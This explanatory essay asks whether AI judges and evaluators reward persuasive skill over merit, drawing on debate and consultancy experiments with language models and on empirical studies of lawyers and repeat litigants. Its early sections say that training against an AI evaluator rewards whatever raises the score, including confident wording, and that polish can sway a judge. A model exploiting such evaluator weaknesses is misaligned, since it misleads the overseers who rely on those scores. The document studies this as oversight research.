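# Do AI judges and evaluators reward the more skilled arguer?

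## What does it mean to reward skill over merit, and how can it be measured?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates what people or other models have written. It may grade an answer, supply the reward used to train another model, or decide a dispute between two parties. Some writers argue better than others, so AI judges raise the same worry that courts have long had, that the side with the weaker case may win because it argued more skillfully.

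Merit means how strong a side's case is on the facts and the rules, whoever argues it. An advocate is a person or model that argues for one side. The skill effect is the change in a side's chance of winning when only its advocate changes. A judge rewards skill over merit when the skill effect is large enough to make the weaker case win.

### What AI judges do

Grading is the most ordinary use. A developer with thousands of answers to check sends each one to a language model with the question and marking instructions, and gets back a score or a choice between two answers. The model isn't settling a dispute, so "evaluator" is a more natural word for it than "judge".

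In training by AI feedback, the evaluator's verdict becomes a reward. The model in training writes several answers to the same prompt, the evaluator scores or ranks them in place of human raters, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high scorers more likely. Training therefore produces more of whatever raises the score, including confident wording if that raises it.

Deciding disputes is the most contentious use of AI evaluators. Suttle and Lillis (2026) note in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools* that people have proposed language models as assistants to courts and government agencies, and even as first-instance decision-makers. A model deciding a dispute receives arguments from two parties who want opposite outcomes.

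Researchers also set up artificial disputes, mainly to find out whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compare two such procedures in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds. Both can read the earlier rounds, and at the end a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. Researchers hope that each debater will expose falsehoods in the other's argument that the judge could not have exposed alone. In consultancy, one model argues unopposed for an answer assigned by the experimenters, and the judge can ask questions. The assigned answer may be right or wrong, and the judge does not know which.

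### Why a good judge is open to argument

Deleting the advocates' arguments from the file would stop them from influencing an AI judge, but few people would want such a judge to decide their case. Legal systems generally hold that a decision-maker must hear both sides (*audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side"), and Suttle and Lillis point out that a hearing is worth little if nothing said in it could change the result. They give a modern reason for the rule, which is that fairness gives each party a right to put its case, and an older one, which is that a judge who has heard everybody is more likely to get the answer right. Only the second reason applies to grading and training rewards, where no party has a right to a hearing, but it applies fully. An evaluator that ignored a sound explanation of why an unusual answer is correct would be a worse evaluator.

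A judge can also fail in the opposite way, by agreeing with whoever spoke last or spoke best. Suttle and Lillis borrow from the legal theorist Amaya the idea that a good judge avoids both "floppiness and fleetingness" and "rigidity and stubbornness". So it is not necessarily a fault if arguments change an AI judge's verdict. It depends on what caused the change.

One advocate can do better than another by finding a point that the judge would have missed. Suppose a landlord sues to evict a tenant, and the tenant's advocate works out from two dates in the file that the landlord gave notice a day too late. The judge had both dates but had not connected them, so the judge now knows something relevant and the decision may well improve. A different advocate might make the same point, with no new fact or rule, in better-organised and more confident prose. If the judge sides with the tenant only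 in the version with better prose, the extra success came from presentation, which gave the judge no further reason to decide that way.

Suttle and Lillis distinguish making new points from presenting the same points better, and most of the argument about AI judges depends on this difference. The distinction is less clear than the example suggests. They count logical structure as part of presentation, along with style, but a clear structure can help a judge follow a valid argument that they would miss in a muddled brief with the same information. New points can also make a decision worse, as when an advocate for the wrong side finds three true but unrepresentative facts. Finding points can improve a decision, and tends to when someone competent is also finding points for the other side, but polishing the style alone cannot improve it in this way.

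### Testing where the right answer is known

If experimenters know the right answer to a question (the ground truth), they can have the same advocate argue for it and for a wrong answer, and compare how often the judge agrees with each.

Khan and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories roughly 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Only the advocates could read the story, so the judge depended on them for the facts, apart from a tool that marked which quotations matched the text. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the consultant argued for both in turn. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore be right exactly half the time.

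The judge's accuracy in consultancy is the average of how often the consultant wins when arguing for the right answer and how often it loses when arguing for the wrong one. If a consultant wins 90% of the time when right and 70% when wrong, accuracy is (90 + 30) / 2, or 60%. A more skilled consultant might win 95% and 75%. The judge is then persuaded more often, but accuracy is still 60% because both win rates rose equally. If the new consultant instead wins 90% when right and 85% when wrong, accuracy falls to 52.5%. Accuracy depends on the gap between the two win rates, which greater skill can widen, narrow or leave unchanged.

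The same logic works for an evaluator that grades answers. The experimenter adds persuasive wording to a wrong answer and a right one, without changing the content of either, and compares the grades before and after. If a grade rises, the wording caused it, because nothing else changed.

This design needs an answer key, which nobody has for many of the disputes where people most want a judge.

### Testing where nobody knows the right answer

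Suttle and Lillis wanted hard legal questions, meaning ones on which competent experts disagree. As a proxy, they used 15 appeals in which at least one judge dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models served as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. For each trial, they randomly drew a case and then one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and an AI judge decided who should win.

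Randomly assigning advocates to sides helps separate skill from merit. Some of the 15 cases may heavily favour one party, but over many trials every advocate gets the stronger side about as often as the weaker one, so the differences in merit average out. If it makes no difference who argues, each advocate wins about half of its trials. Khan and colleagues use a similar method, but swap the sides exactly. Two debaters argue a set of questions, then trade answers and argue them again, and the experimenters average the win rates.

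Suttle and Lillis turn the departure from one half into a measure of persuadability. For a given judge and a given pair of advocates,

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each advocate beat the other and n is the number of trials. If one wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. The scale runs from 0, where the two advocates do equally well, to 0.5, where one of them always wins. They also compute an average over all pairs of advocates, which gives a sense of how a judge behaves with a mixed population of arguers.

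Because the formula takes an absolute value, chance alone pushes the score above zero. In 100 trials between advocates who make no difference, p₂ averages about 0.04, so small values need a significance test. The score also depends on both the judge and the pair of advocates. It will be near zero with any judge if the advocates are equally good, and high with most judges if one is far better than the other.

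Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones, because very different AI judges can score zero. One might read the facts, form a view of the law and keep to it regardless of the briefs. Another might always pick the argument that appears first. Since the order is random, each advocate would still win half the time before the second judge, even though it ignores what they argue. A model that can't tell which argument is better can't be swayed by its quality, so it will also appear to resist persuasion.

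Suttle and Lillis therefore ran further checks. They repeated trials with the parties and arguments in reverse order, which should not change the outcome of a legal case. A judge whose decisions do change has position bias if it tends to favour the side in one position, and is unstable if there is no pattern. They also ran a one-sided test, in which the model decides a case from the facts and the legal question alone, then reads an argument for the opposite outcome, and the experimenters count how often it switches. A model with its own view of the case should mostly keep its decision, while one that cannot weigh arguments will tend to accept any single argument and decide more or less at random when it gets two. They found signs of both patterns among the 20 judge set-ups they tested. Even a judge that passes every check may give the same wrong answer each time, and the swap design cannot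 detect that.

High scores don't show whether the stronger advocates won by finding better points or by writing more persuasively. To help separate the two, Suttle and Lillis varied what the advocates knew. In one condition the advocates saw only the facts and the central legal question. In the other they also saw a summary of the arguments made by the lawyers in the real case, which presumably included the best ones available. The summary should help weak advocates catch up if they lose because they miss points, but make little difference if they lose because they write less persuasively. The test is indirect, since a weak advocate may also fail to make good use of a point it is given.

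### A simple model of merit and skill

Merit and skill both affect who wins, so it is useful to have a rule for how they combine. The simplest one multiplies odds:

odds of winning = merit odds × skill factor

Merit odds are the odds that a side would win if both advocates were equally skilled. A side that would win 75% of the time at equal skill has merit odds of 3 to 1. The skill factor is 1 when the advocates are equally skilled, above 1 when the side has the better advocate, and below 1 when it has the worse one.

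Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank themselves, give a convenient scale for the skill factor. Each player has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Khan and colleagues apply the same formula to debaters:

chance that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

E₁ and E₂ are the two ratings. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10, and a 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of 10, about 3.16.

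If the side with the 3-to-1 case has an advocate rated 200 Elo points below the opponent's, its odds fall to 3/3.16, or about 0.95 to 1. Its chance of winning drops from 75% to 49%. Merit odds of 3 to 1 are equivalent to about 191 Elo points, so a larger rating deficit makes the better case the underdog. Khan and colleagues directly measure something close to this equivalence between merit and rating points. They fit two ratings to each debater, one for when it argues the correct answer and one for when it argues the incorrect answer. The difference is the number of points a debater gains with that judge from being right.

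The model also shows why p₂ depends on the choice of cases. Suppose one advocate has a skill factor of 3 over another. In an evenly balanced case, the better advocate wins 75% of the time from either side, so p₂ is 0.25. In a case where one party has merit odds of 9 to 1, the better advocate wins 96% of the time for the strong party and 25% for the weak one. That averages to about 61%, so p₂ is 0.11. The judge's sensitivity to skill, as a multiplier on the odds, is the same in both cases, but it changes the win rate more when the merits are evenly balanced.

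Economists who study litigation arrived at nearly the same model by another road. Hirshleifer and Osborne (2001), in *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle*, proposed what they call a litigation success function, in which a plaintiff's success depends on the defendant's true degree of fault and on the effort each side invests. With F for fault (between 0 and 1), X and Y for the plaintiff's and the defendant's effort, and α for how decisive effort is, it reads:

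plaintiff's chance = F·X^α / (F·X^α + (1 − F)·Y^α)

Dividing the plaintiff's chance of winning by the defendant's gives odds of F/(1 − F) × (X/Y)^α, which is merit odds times a skill factor. De Mot and Faure (2016), in *Third-Party Financing and Litigation Expenditures*, note that only fault matters when both sides make equal efforts, and only effort matters when the case is perfectly balanced. A defendant who is wholly at fault loses to any plaintiff who makes some effort. If F = 0.75 and the defendant puts in twice the plaintiff's effort, the plaintiff's odds drop from 3 to 1.5 (a 60% chance of winning) with α = 1, but only to about 2.1 (a 68% chance) with α = 0.5. Effort isn't quite the same as skill, since a good lawyer gets more out of an hour than a poor one, but the algebra is the same if X and Y stand for effective effort.

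*Litigation and the Product Rule* (De Mot and Miceli, 2019) offers a justification for multiplying effort by the quality of the case. In its model, each side produces evidence in proportion to that product. The court does not see how hard either side worked. It starts with a prior belief and updates it by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, using the ratio of the two sides' evidence. If the parties do not know the court's prior and treat every prior as equally likely, the plaintiff's chance of winning a single issue is given by the formula above with α = 1. A skill effect can therefore arise even when the judge reasons correctly from the evidence, because a side that works harder produces more evidence for a case of the same quality.

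The model also implies that court records can show outcomes tracking merit perfectly even when the court is very sensitive to effort, so long as the two sides are evenly matched. When both parties have the same stakes and costs, they choose the same level of effort in equilibrium, and the plaintiff wins with probability F. *Rent Seeking and Bias in Appeals Systems* (Friehe and Wohlschlegel, 2017) credits this result to Hirshleifer and Osborne, who define "justice" as exactly this match between success and fault. The sensitivity appears when the sides are unevenly matched. For example, if each hour of argument costs the plaintiff twice what it costs the defendant, the plaintiff buys half as much as the defendant, and with α = 1 the plaintiff's chance of winning again falls from 75% to 60%.

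Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, find it unrealistic that in Hirshleifer and Osborne's function, enough effort can bring any case that is not completely hopeless arbitrarily close to certain victory. They argue that even unlimited argument may fail to prove a claim. In their alternative, each side's arguments have a fixed strength, and the unsound part of an argument helps the opponent. If 80% of the plaintiff's argument is sound and 70% of the defendant's is, the plaintiff's chance of winning stays between 30% and 80% however much effort either side makes. The objection seems right for lopsided cases, where the odds model probably overstates the effect of skill, but it matters less for closely matched ones. Neither model separates the effect of better points from the effect of better prose, so experiments have to do that.

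### Why raw win rates mislead

Parties with good advocates may win more often for reasons that have nothing to do with advocacy, so comparing win rates alone isn't enough to measure whether judges reward skill.

Suppose a court hears 100 strong cases, each with an 80% chance of success, and 100 weak ones, each with a 40% chance, and lawyers make no difference to the outcome. A well-known firm can pick its clients and takes 75 of the strong cases and 25 of the weak ones. A lesser-known firm takes the rest. On average, the well-known firm wins 70% of its cases and the other firm wins 50%. The 20-point gap looks like an effect of skill, but it comes entirely from which cases each firm took. Selection can also hide skill if people hire the best advocate they can find only when they are in serious trouble, because good advocates then get more of the weak cases and their win rates understate how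 much they help.

The disputes that judges decide are also not a fair sample of all disputes, because parties who agree on who would win have good reason to settle. The sample also depends on who sues. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* assumes that individuals vary more than corporations in how readily they go to court. From this it derives predictions about how often cases go to trial, depending on which kind of party is on each side, and about how often plaintiffs win. The argument does not require one side to argue better than the other.

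AI evaluators have a similar problem. Stronger models tend to write answers that are both more often correct and better phrased, so one would expect polished answers to get higher grades even from an evaluator that ignored polish. The problem is easier to address with AI judges than with human courts, because an experimenter can give the same model the same case with different advocates, as many times as the budget allows, and the model need not remember earlier rounds. A court hears a case only once, so the nearest equivalent is to assign legal help by lottery and compare the people who got a lawyer with those who did not.

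## How much does a lawyer change the outcome in a human court?

People with lawyers do much better in court than people without them. Mitchell Levy counted outcomes in American federal civil cases for *Empirical Patterns of Pro Se Litigation in Federal District Courts* (2018; "pro se" means representing oneself). Plaintiffs won about half of the cases that reached a judgment when both sides had lawyers, but only about 4% when only the defendant had one. In a 2010 review of studies of many kinds of civil hearing, the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur found that people with lawyers were between 17% and 1,380% more likely to win.

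About three-quarters of the roughly twenty million civil cases filed in US state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026).

Some of this gap may come from selection, as in the earlier example of the two law firms. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of studies comparing represented with unrepresented parties and concluded that almost all of them were unreliable, though not necessarily wrong. They trusted only two, both of which had assigned legal help at random.

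### Being offered a lawyer and having one

One of those two trials took place in Manhattan's housing court, in a city where nearly all landlords had lawyers but only about one tenant in eight did. Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001), in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, recruited tenants waiting in line at the clerk's office to answer a claim for unpaid rent. A legal aid attorney checked that each tenant was poor enough to qualify, faced eviction and stood to gain from legal help. A card in a numbered envelope then determined whether the tenant was offered a free lawyer or returned to the same place in line. Each group had 134 tenants. The same three judges heard both groups' cases without knowing which tenants were in the study.

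The court gave judgment against 52% of tenants in the control group and 32% of those offered a lawyer. The rate of defaults and failures to appear was also lower among tenants offered a lawyer, at 16% compared with 28%. They also had fewer eviction warrants and more settlements that required the landlord to make repairs or reduce the rent.

The 20-point difference in judgments is the effect of being offered a lawyer, which probably understates the effect of having one. Only 75 of the 134 tenants in the treatment group (56%) got a lawyer, largely because the project had first planned to give some of them only advice or a paralegal's help. Five control tenants found lawyers on their own. The offer therefore raised the chance of having a lawyer by about 52 percentage points. If it affected judgments only by getting people lawyers, then having a lawyer made a difference of about 38 points (20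 divided by 0.52) for tenants who got one because of the offer. Seron and colleagues used a regression version of this calculation, called instrumental variables. If some of the 59 treatment tenants who never got a lawyer received useful advice instead, 38 points is too high.

The article's abstract gives another pair of figures, with judgments against 22% of tenants who had lawyers and 51% of those who didn't. These figures match the result of grouping all 268 tenants by whether they actually had a lawyer, regardless of what their envelope contained. Grouping them this way brings back the selection problem that the envelopes were meant to remove.

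Seron and colleagues describe the benefit as "independent of the merits of the case". Random assignment does even out the merits between the groups, but that doesn't mean the lawyers won cases the tenants should have lost. The project looked for tenants who were entitled to government help with the rent, or whose landlords had overcharged them or left them without heat. With many such tenants in the study, lawyers could have moved the results closer to what the law required, but this can't be checked because the court records don't show which side should have won.

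### A trial in which the offer made little difference

Greiner and Pattanayak studied people in Massachusetts whose unemployment benefits were in dispute. An administrative law judge hears these appeals afresh, with witnesses. Claimants telephoned the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office supervised by experienced lawyers, and the researchers randomised which of them were offered representation. Between 2008 and 2010, 78 claimants received an offer and 129 did not.

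Of the claimants with an offer, 76% won, compared with 72% of those without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16, or to a gain of 9 if the calculation also uses what the researchers knew about each claimant. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a trial of this size could easily have missed a modest one. The offer increased the time between interview and decision from about 37 days to about 53. Around a third of the Bureau's clients had wrongly lost their benefits at the first stage and would get them back on appeal, so the delay probably made them wait longer for money.

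Here too, being offered a lawyer is not the same as having one. More than 90% of the claimants with an offer had representation, but about 39% of those without one probably found it elsewhere. Some readers of drafts urged the researchers to compare everyone who had a lawyer with everyone who didn't. Greiner and Pattanayak refused, arguing that people who keep looking after one office turns them down are likely to be energetic and articulate, and so more likely to win anyway. Some claimants may instead have found representation because the Bureau's students referred them to a second legal aid office. The students may have done this for the most sympathetic cases, which would also bias the comparison. The researchers tried to estimate the effect of actually having a lawyer, but got an interval running from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, which they called useless.

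Greiner and Pattanayak offer three explanations for the missing benefit. The Bureau may have attracted people who could already cope, since control claimants who brought their own appeals, represented or not, won 65% of them, compared with 47% across the state. The judges, who started the questioning of witnesses themselves, may have helped claimants who had no lawyer. Or the issues may have been easy enough for most people to handle. Greiner and Pattanayak suspect the first explanation played a substantial part, but their trial can't separate it from the other two.

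### Evictions and divorces

The same pair, with Jonathan Hennessy, then ran two trials with Massachusetts tenants facing eviction. In *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012), they describe persuading legal aid programmes to randomise which tenants were offered a full attorney-client relationship and which got only limited help. The trials therefore compare having a lawyer to having limited help, whereas the New York trial mostly compared having a lawyer to having no help.

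A study in a specialised housing court found no statistically significant evidence that offering tenants full representation helped them keep their homes or improved their finances. *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013), by the same researchers, reports a different result from a district court, which hears many kinds of case. About two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation there kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others.

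Their slides on the two trials, *Randomized Evaluation*, help explain the contrast. In the housing court, a court-employed specialist met the parties on the day of the hearing, told them how the case was likely to go and pressed them to settle. The specialists also investigated facts, and when mediation failed, the judge pushed for a settlement too. The district court programme sought out tenants early and screened them individually, and the slides describe its lawyers' style as "aggressive, confrontational, scary". With so many differences, it's hard to say which mattered most. A lawyer may make less difference where court staff already do part of a lawyer's work, but the district court programme may also have picked better cases or fought them harder.

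The largest effect in any of these trials comes from divorces with almost nothing to argue about. *Trapped in Marriage* (Degnan, Ferriss and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial with a Philadelphia organisation that matches poor people with volunteer lawyers. The organisation tried to find a lawyer for 74 people who wanted a divorce. It referred another 237 to self-help or low-cost services and offered to answer their questions by telephone. Within three years, 45.9% of the first group had ended their marriages in Philadelphia, where the rules required them to file, compared with 8.9% of the second. Many people without help had apparently filed in other Pennsylvania counties and risked having their cases thrown out. Counting those divorces narrows the gap to 50.0% against 25.3%.

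Actually having a lawyer has an even larger estimated effect, about 87 percentage points in Philadelphia and 64 when the other counties are included, although the second estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 90. Only one of the 237 people in the control group got a Philadelphia divorce without a lawyer and without the other spouse starting the case.

Few of these couples had anything for a judge to decide. Custody and support are separate proceedings in Pennsylvania, and more than 80% of the divorces in the group with lawyers involved no financial arrangement. In the later version of the study, *Using Random Assignment to Measure Court Accessibility for Low-Income Divorce Seekers*, Greiner, Degnan and colleagues (2021) blame compulsory waiting periods, short opening hours and paperwork that sometimes required a photocopier or a typewriter.

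The trials are easier to compare on the odds scale used earlier for the skill factor. The last column below shows the odds of a good outcome with an offer divided by the odds without one.

| Case and good outcome | Offered a lawyer | Not offered | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York eviction: no judgment against the tenant | 68% | 48% | 2.3 |
| Massachusetts unemployment appeal: claimant wins | 76.4% | 71.7% | 1.3 |
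| Massachusetts district court eviction: tenant keeps home | about 67% | about 33% | about 4 |
| Philadelphia divorce: granted in Philadelphia | 45.9% | 8.9% | 8.7 |
| Philadelphia divorce: granted in any of seven counties | 50.0% | 25.3% | 3.0 |

The unemployment multiplier is not statistically distinguishable from 1. None of these numbers measures persuasion alone, and the divorce figures hardly measure it at all.

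Between 2016 and 2019, New York City extended free lawyers in housing court to low-income tenants one area at a time. Cassidy and Currie, in *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court*, used this staggered rollout in place of a lottery and found that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes. This fits the result of the older Manhattan trial, on a much larger scale. But a lottery for a few hundred tenants can't show what happens when landlords adjust to such a programme. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, found that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month within two years.

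### Does it matter which lawyer?

Giving a lawyer to someone who had none changes many things at once, including whether the papers are in order and how the court treats the person who hands them in. Swapping one lawyer for another changes few of those things and is closer to the experiments on AI judges, in which every side has an advocate.

David Abrams and Albert Yoon studied a public defender's office in Las Vegas that assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. In *The Luck of the Draw*, published in 2007, they report that clients of a lawyer with ten years' experience served 17% less time on average than clients of a first-year lawyer. The law school a lawyer attended made no significant difference. Lawyers may improve with practice, or the weaker ones may leave, but in either case a defendant's sentence depended partly on which lawyer the office happened to assign.

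Philadelphia assigned lawyers almost at random to murder defendants too poor to hire one. One in five went to the city's Defender Association, and judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the two groups in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012). The Defender Association's clients had a 19% lower rate of murder convictions, were 62% less likely to get a life sentence, and had a 24% shorter expected time in prison. These reductions are relative, so the conviction rates differed by less than 19 percentage points.

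These effects are large for a comparison between two qualified lawyers, but they may not come from speaking well in court. The private lawyers earned low fees that gave them little reason to prepare, often worked alone, and depended on judges for their next appointment. The defenders had salaries and worked in teams with investigators. Most American felony cases end in a plea bargain, so much of a defence lawyer's skill goes into finding facts and negotiating with the prosecutor. Under the definition used so far, all of this counts as part of the skill effect, because only the advocate changed. But if a judge or jury were persuaded by a witness whom only the better-funded team had found, they would be responding to evidence rather than to skill at arguing.

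### What lawyers contribute

Sandefur's 2015 meta-analysis, *Elements of Professional Expertise*, pools the results of earlier studies of American civil cases. She distinguishes a lawyer's substantive expertise, which is knowledge of the law and its procedures, from relational expertise, which is skill in dealing with the people and customs of a particular court. She found that much of lawyers' advantage comes from taking steps that are simple for them but too hard for other people, and from getting courts to follow their own rules, rather than from mastering difficult law. She also suggests that a lawyer's presence works as an endorsement, so that a judge takes a poor tenant's claim more seriously.

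Nearly all the studies she pooled compared people who had lawyers with people who did not, a weakness Greiner and Pattanayak had criticized. The trials provide a separate check, and on the whole they support her. The effect was largest in the Philadelphia divorces, which had the simplest law, and smallest in the unemployment hearings, where the judge did much of the questioning.

The Manhattan housing trial also fits fairly well. Its lawyers were mostly volunteers from corporate firms who had never practised in housing court and took on one or two clients each, so the tenants' better results didn't come from having brilliant housing litigators. Legal aid staff guided the lawyers closely. These staff told Seron and colleagues that the lawyers had worked out how much rent the tenant really owed, negotiated time to pay, chased the welfare office for money it had failed to send or had sent to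 the wrong landlord, and got rent reduced for repairs the landlord hadn't made. The researchers also thought that the mere appearance of a lawyer might have been critical, which is close to Sandefur's idea of endorsement, but they couldn't test this.

Lawyers may have achieved a good part of this result by getting people to turn up, before any argument on the merits. Defaults and failures to appear fell by about 12 percentage points, and judgments against tenants fell by 20. Attendance could account for at most about 12 of the 20 points, assuming that every default led to a judgment and that nobody who avoided a default lost later.

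The district court eviction results are harder to explain by paperwork. Almost all the tenants, including those in the control group, had help from a staff attorney with their formal answer and their requests for evidence, yet full representation still seems to have doubled the share who kept their homes. Either later procedural steps mattered a great deal, or the lawyers contributed something that forms could not, such as a credible threat to take the landlord to trial. Similarly, every lawyer in the comparisons between criminal lawyers had the professional title and knew how to file a motion, but the choice of lawyer still changed sentences. Sandefur's account seems right about why having any lawyer helps so much in crowded civil courts, but less complete about why some lawyers get better results than others.

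### How much of the effect is skill in arguing?

The unemployment trial comes closest to testing advocacy in front of a judge. The appeals couldn't settle, so they usually went to a hearing. The Harvard students prepared their clients to testify, questioned witnesses, made closing statements and sometimes gave the judge a written legal argument. If skilled argument were lawyers' main contribution, one would expect a large effect here, but the trial found no clear effect. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because many people in the control group also had representation and these claimants were probably more capable than most. Still, the effects were much larger in New York housing court and Philadelphia divorce court, where a lot depended on turning up, negotiating and filing the right papers.

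Argument itself probably matters more when both sides have good lawyers and the facts are settled, as in the US Supreme Court. Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who appeared before him in his notes. Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs used these grades in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2006) to predict how the justices voted in cases from 1970 to 1994. Justices were more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had the better grade, even after the researchers accounted for each justice's political leanings.

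Higher grades may partly reflect stronger cases, so this doesn't prove that eloquence wins votes. A lawyer with a strong case gets less awkward questions and can give answers that hold up better. Blackmun may also have given higher grades to lawyers he already agreed with. Nobody assigned the lawyers to sides at random or had them swap sides and argue again, as the experimenters did with AI debaters. A good grade could reflect better legal reasons just as easily as better delivery.

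An experiment on written claims offers somewhat better evidence because everyone worked from the same facts. Lou and Shin report that in 2022 Toy-Cronin and colleagues asked lay people and trained lawyers to draft claims in a mock online court. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, with exceptions in both directions. The lay writers were worse at reporting legally important details, and sometimes included them confusingly or for no clear purpose. So at least part of the lawyers' advantage came from choosing what to tell the judge. The ratings measured the quality of the drafts, not who would have won.

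Legal style may help very little without a lawyer's judgement. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined complaints filed by people without lawyers. Those it flagged as probably AI-drafted cited more law than the others but succeeded no more often.

For poor people in ordinary civil courts, skill in arguing is probably a minor part of what a lawyer adds, and in the Philadelphia divorces it added almost nothing. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting a case properly before the court, bringing out facts the judge needs, and bargaining with the other side. Skill in arguing may well account for a larger share of the difference between lawyers of unequal ability, but we can't calculate a percentage from these studies because none of them held the facts and legal points fixed and varied only the presentation.

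## Do frequent litigants win because they argue better?

Insurers, landlords, lenders and government agencies go to court regularly, often against people who have never been there before. They tend to win more of their cases. The legal scholar Marc Galanter gave the best-known explanation in his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, which he called speculative.

### Galanter's nine advantages

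A repeat player, in Galanter's sense, expects to be in many similar disputes, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to plan for the long run. Frequent court appearances alone are not enough. Galanter's example is a destitute alcoholic, who may be the most common repeat player but is too poor to benefit. A one-time party usually has either so much at stake that losing would be a disaster, or so little that the claim isn't worth the cost of pursuing.

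Galanter lists nine advantages of the repeat player. He doesn't sort them by whether they involve arguing, but most of them don't.

| What a repeat player can do | Is it a matter of arguing better? |
|---|---|
| Write the contract and keep records with future disputes in mind | No |
| Build expertise, keep specialists on call and start each case cheaply | Partly |
| Get to know court staff and officials | No |
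| Make believable threats in bargaining, because it has a reputation to protect | No |
| Risk losing some cases to do better over the whole series | No |
| Lobby for favourable rules | Not in court |
| Settle or fight each case with an eye to the precedent it might set | Mostly not |
| Tell which new rules will actually change practice | No |
| Pay to make sure that favourable rules take effect | No |

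Galanter illustrates several of these with Stewart Macaulay's study of lawsuits under an American law that required car manufacturers to treat their dealers in good faith. A manufacturer could spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because it cared about the next case too. Its lawyers also had an advantage in arguing, because they improved the same basic brief from one case to the next, while a dealer's lawyer usually started with no experience of that law. But manufacturers could also settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they didn't, so the courts mostly saw cases that suited the manufacturers.

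The resulting precedents would have helped manufacturers in later cases even if both sides argued equally well. A well-drafted contract works the same way. Both improve the merits of the repeat player's case before the dispute begins, so a judge who followed the rules perfectly and ignored how skillfully each side argued would still tend to decide for the repeat player.

### What appeal records show

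In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987) looked for such an advantage in 5,904 decisions by 16 American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. Court opinions rarely include the parties' wealth, so the researchers ranked parties by type, with individuals at the bottom and city and state governments at the top.

These courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60% of the time, which makes any party that mostly defends appeals look successful. Wheeler and colleagues therefore calculated each party's net advantage, which is the share of appeals it won minus the share its opponents won when they appealed against it. Stronger parties won 42.0% of their appeals against weaker ones, and weaker parties won 36.8% of theirs against stronger ones, so the stronger parties' net advantage was 5.2 percentage points. On the odds scale used earlier, an appellant's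 odds of winning were about 1.25 times as high when it was the stronger party.

The gap was wider where it was clearer which party was stronger. Creditors had a net advantage of 9.4 points over debtors, employers 12.2 over employees, and landlords 19.2 over tenants, although the last figure comes from only 94 cases. But individuals did better overall than small businesses, which Galanter's theory wouldn't predict.

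Lawyers from firms won 41.7% of their appeals against lawyers who practised alone, while solo lawyers won 34.7% of their appeals against firms. But the stronger party still had a net advantage of 6.2 points when both sides had solo lawyers and 5.4 points when both had firms. Better arguing could still explain that advantage, since working in a firm is a very crude sign of skill. Wheeler and colleagues also mention a study in which Marvell read the briefs and arguments in 109 appeals. The lawyers Marvell thought did the better job won almost three-quarters of the time. As with Justice Blackmun's grades, some of these lawyers may have looked better because they had better cases.

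Wheeler and colleagues doubt that judges simply favoured business or government. Such a bias should have helped small businesses and small towns too, but both did much worse than their larger counterparts. The researchers think the larger parties were more capable litigants, where capability includes choosing the right cases to appeal as well as arguing them.

The gaps are much larger in the federal courts of appeals, which sit one level below the US Supreme Court. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (Songer, Sheehan and Haire, 1999) covers published decisions from 1925 to 1988. The federal government won 51.3% of its appeals and its opponents won 25.7% of theirs, a net advantage of 25.6 points. The net advantage was 15.6 points for state and local governments, −2.8 for businesses and −12.6 for individuals.

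Some of the government's advantage doesn't come from what its lawyers did. Many convicted defendants bring hopeless appeals, and judges generally have to defer to the expertise of federal agencies. But hopeless criminal appeals can't explain all of it, since the federal government still had a net advantage of 26.7 points over individuals in civil cases.

Songer and colleagues then estimated the effect of litigants' strength, ranked on a four-step scale, after accounting for criminal cases and the judges' political party. Each step up for the appellant raised the appellant's odds of winning by 39%, but each step up for the respondent, who defends the appeal, lowered those odds by only 10%. If strength helped both sides equally, the decrease would be about 28%.

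Songer and colleagues tentatively suggest that this difference comes from choosing which cases to appeal. Money should buy good lawyers and thorough research whether a party is appealing or responding, but only the party that lost in the lower court decides whether to appeal, and an experienced party can save its appeals for promising cases. The same reasoning counts against better arguing as the main cause, because a skilled advocate should help a respondent too. The researchers say their data can't settle which advantage matters most.

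### How settlement distorts win rates

A party can raise its win rate by settling its weaker cases, just as the law firm in the earlier example raised its win rate by picking clients. Suppose an insurer faces 100 claims, with an 80% chance of winning each of 50 claims and a 30% chance of winning each of the others. If it fights them all, it should win about 55%. If it settles the 50 weaker cases, it should win about 80% of those that reach a judge, even if it pays everything the settled claims were worth.

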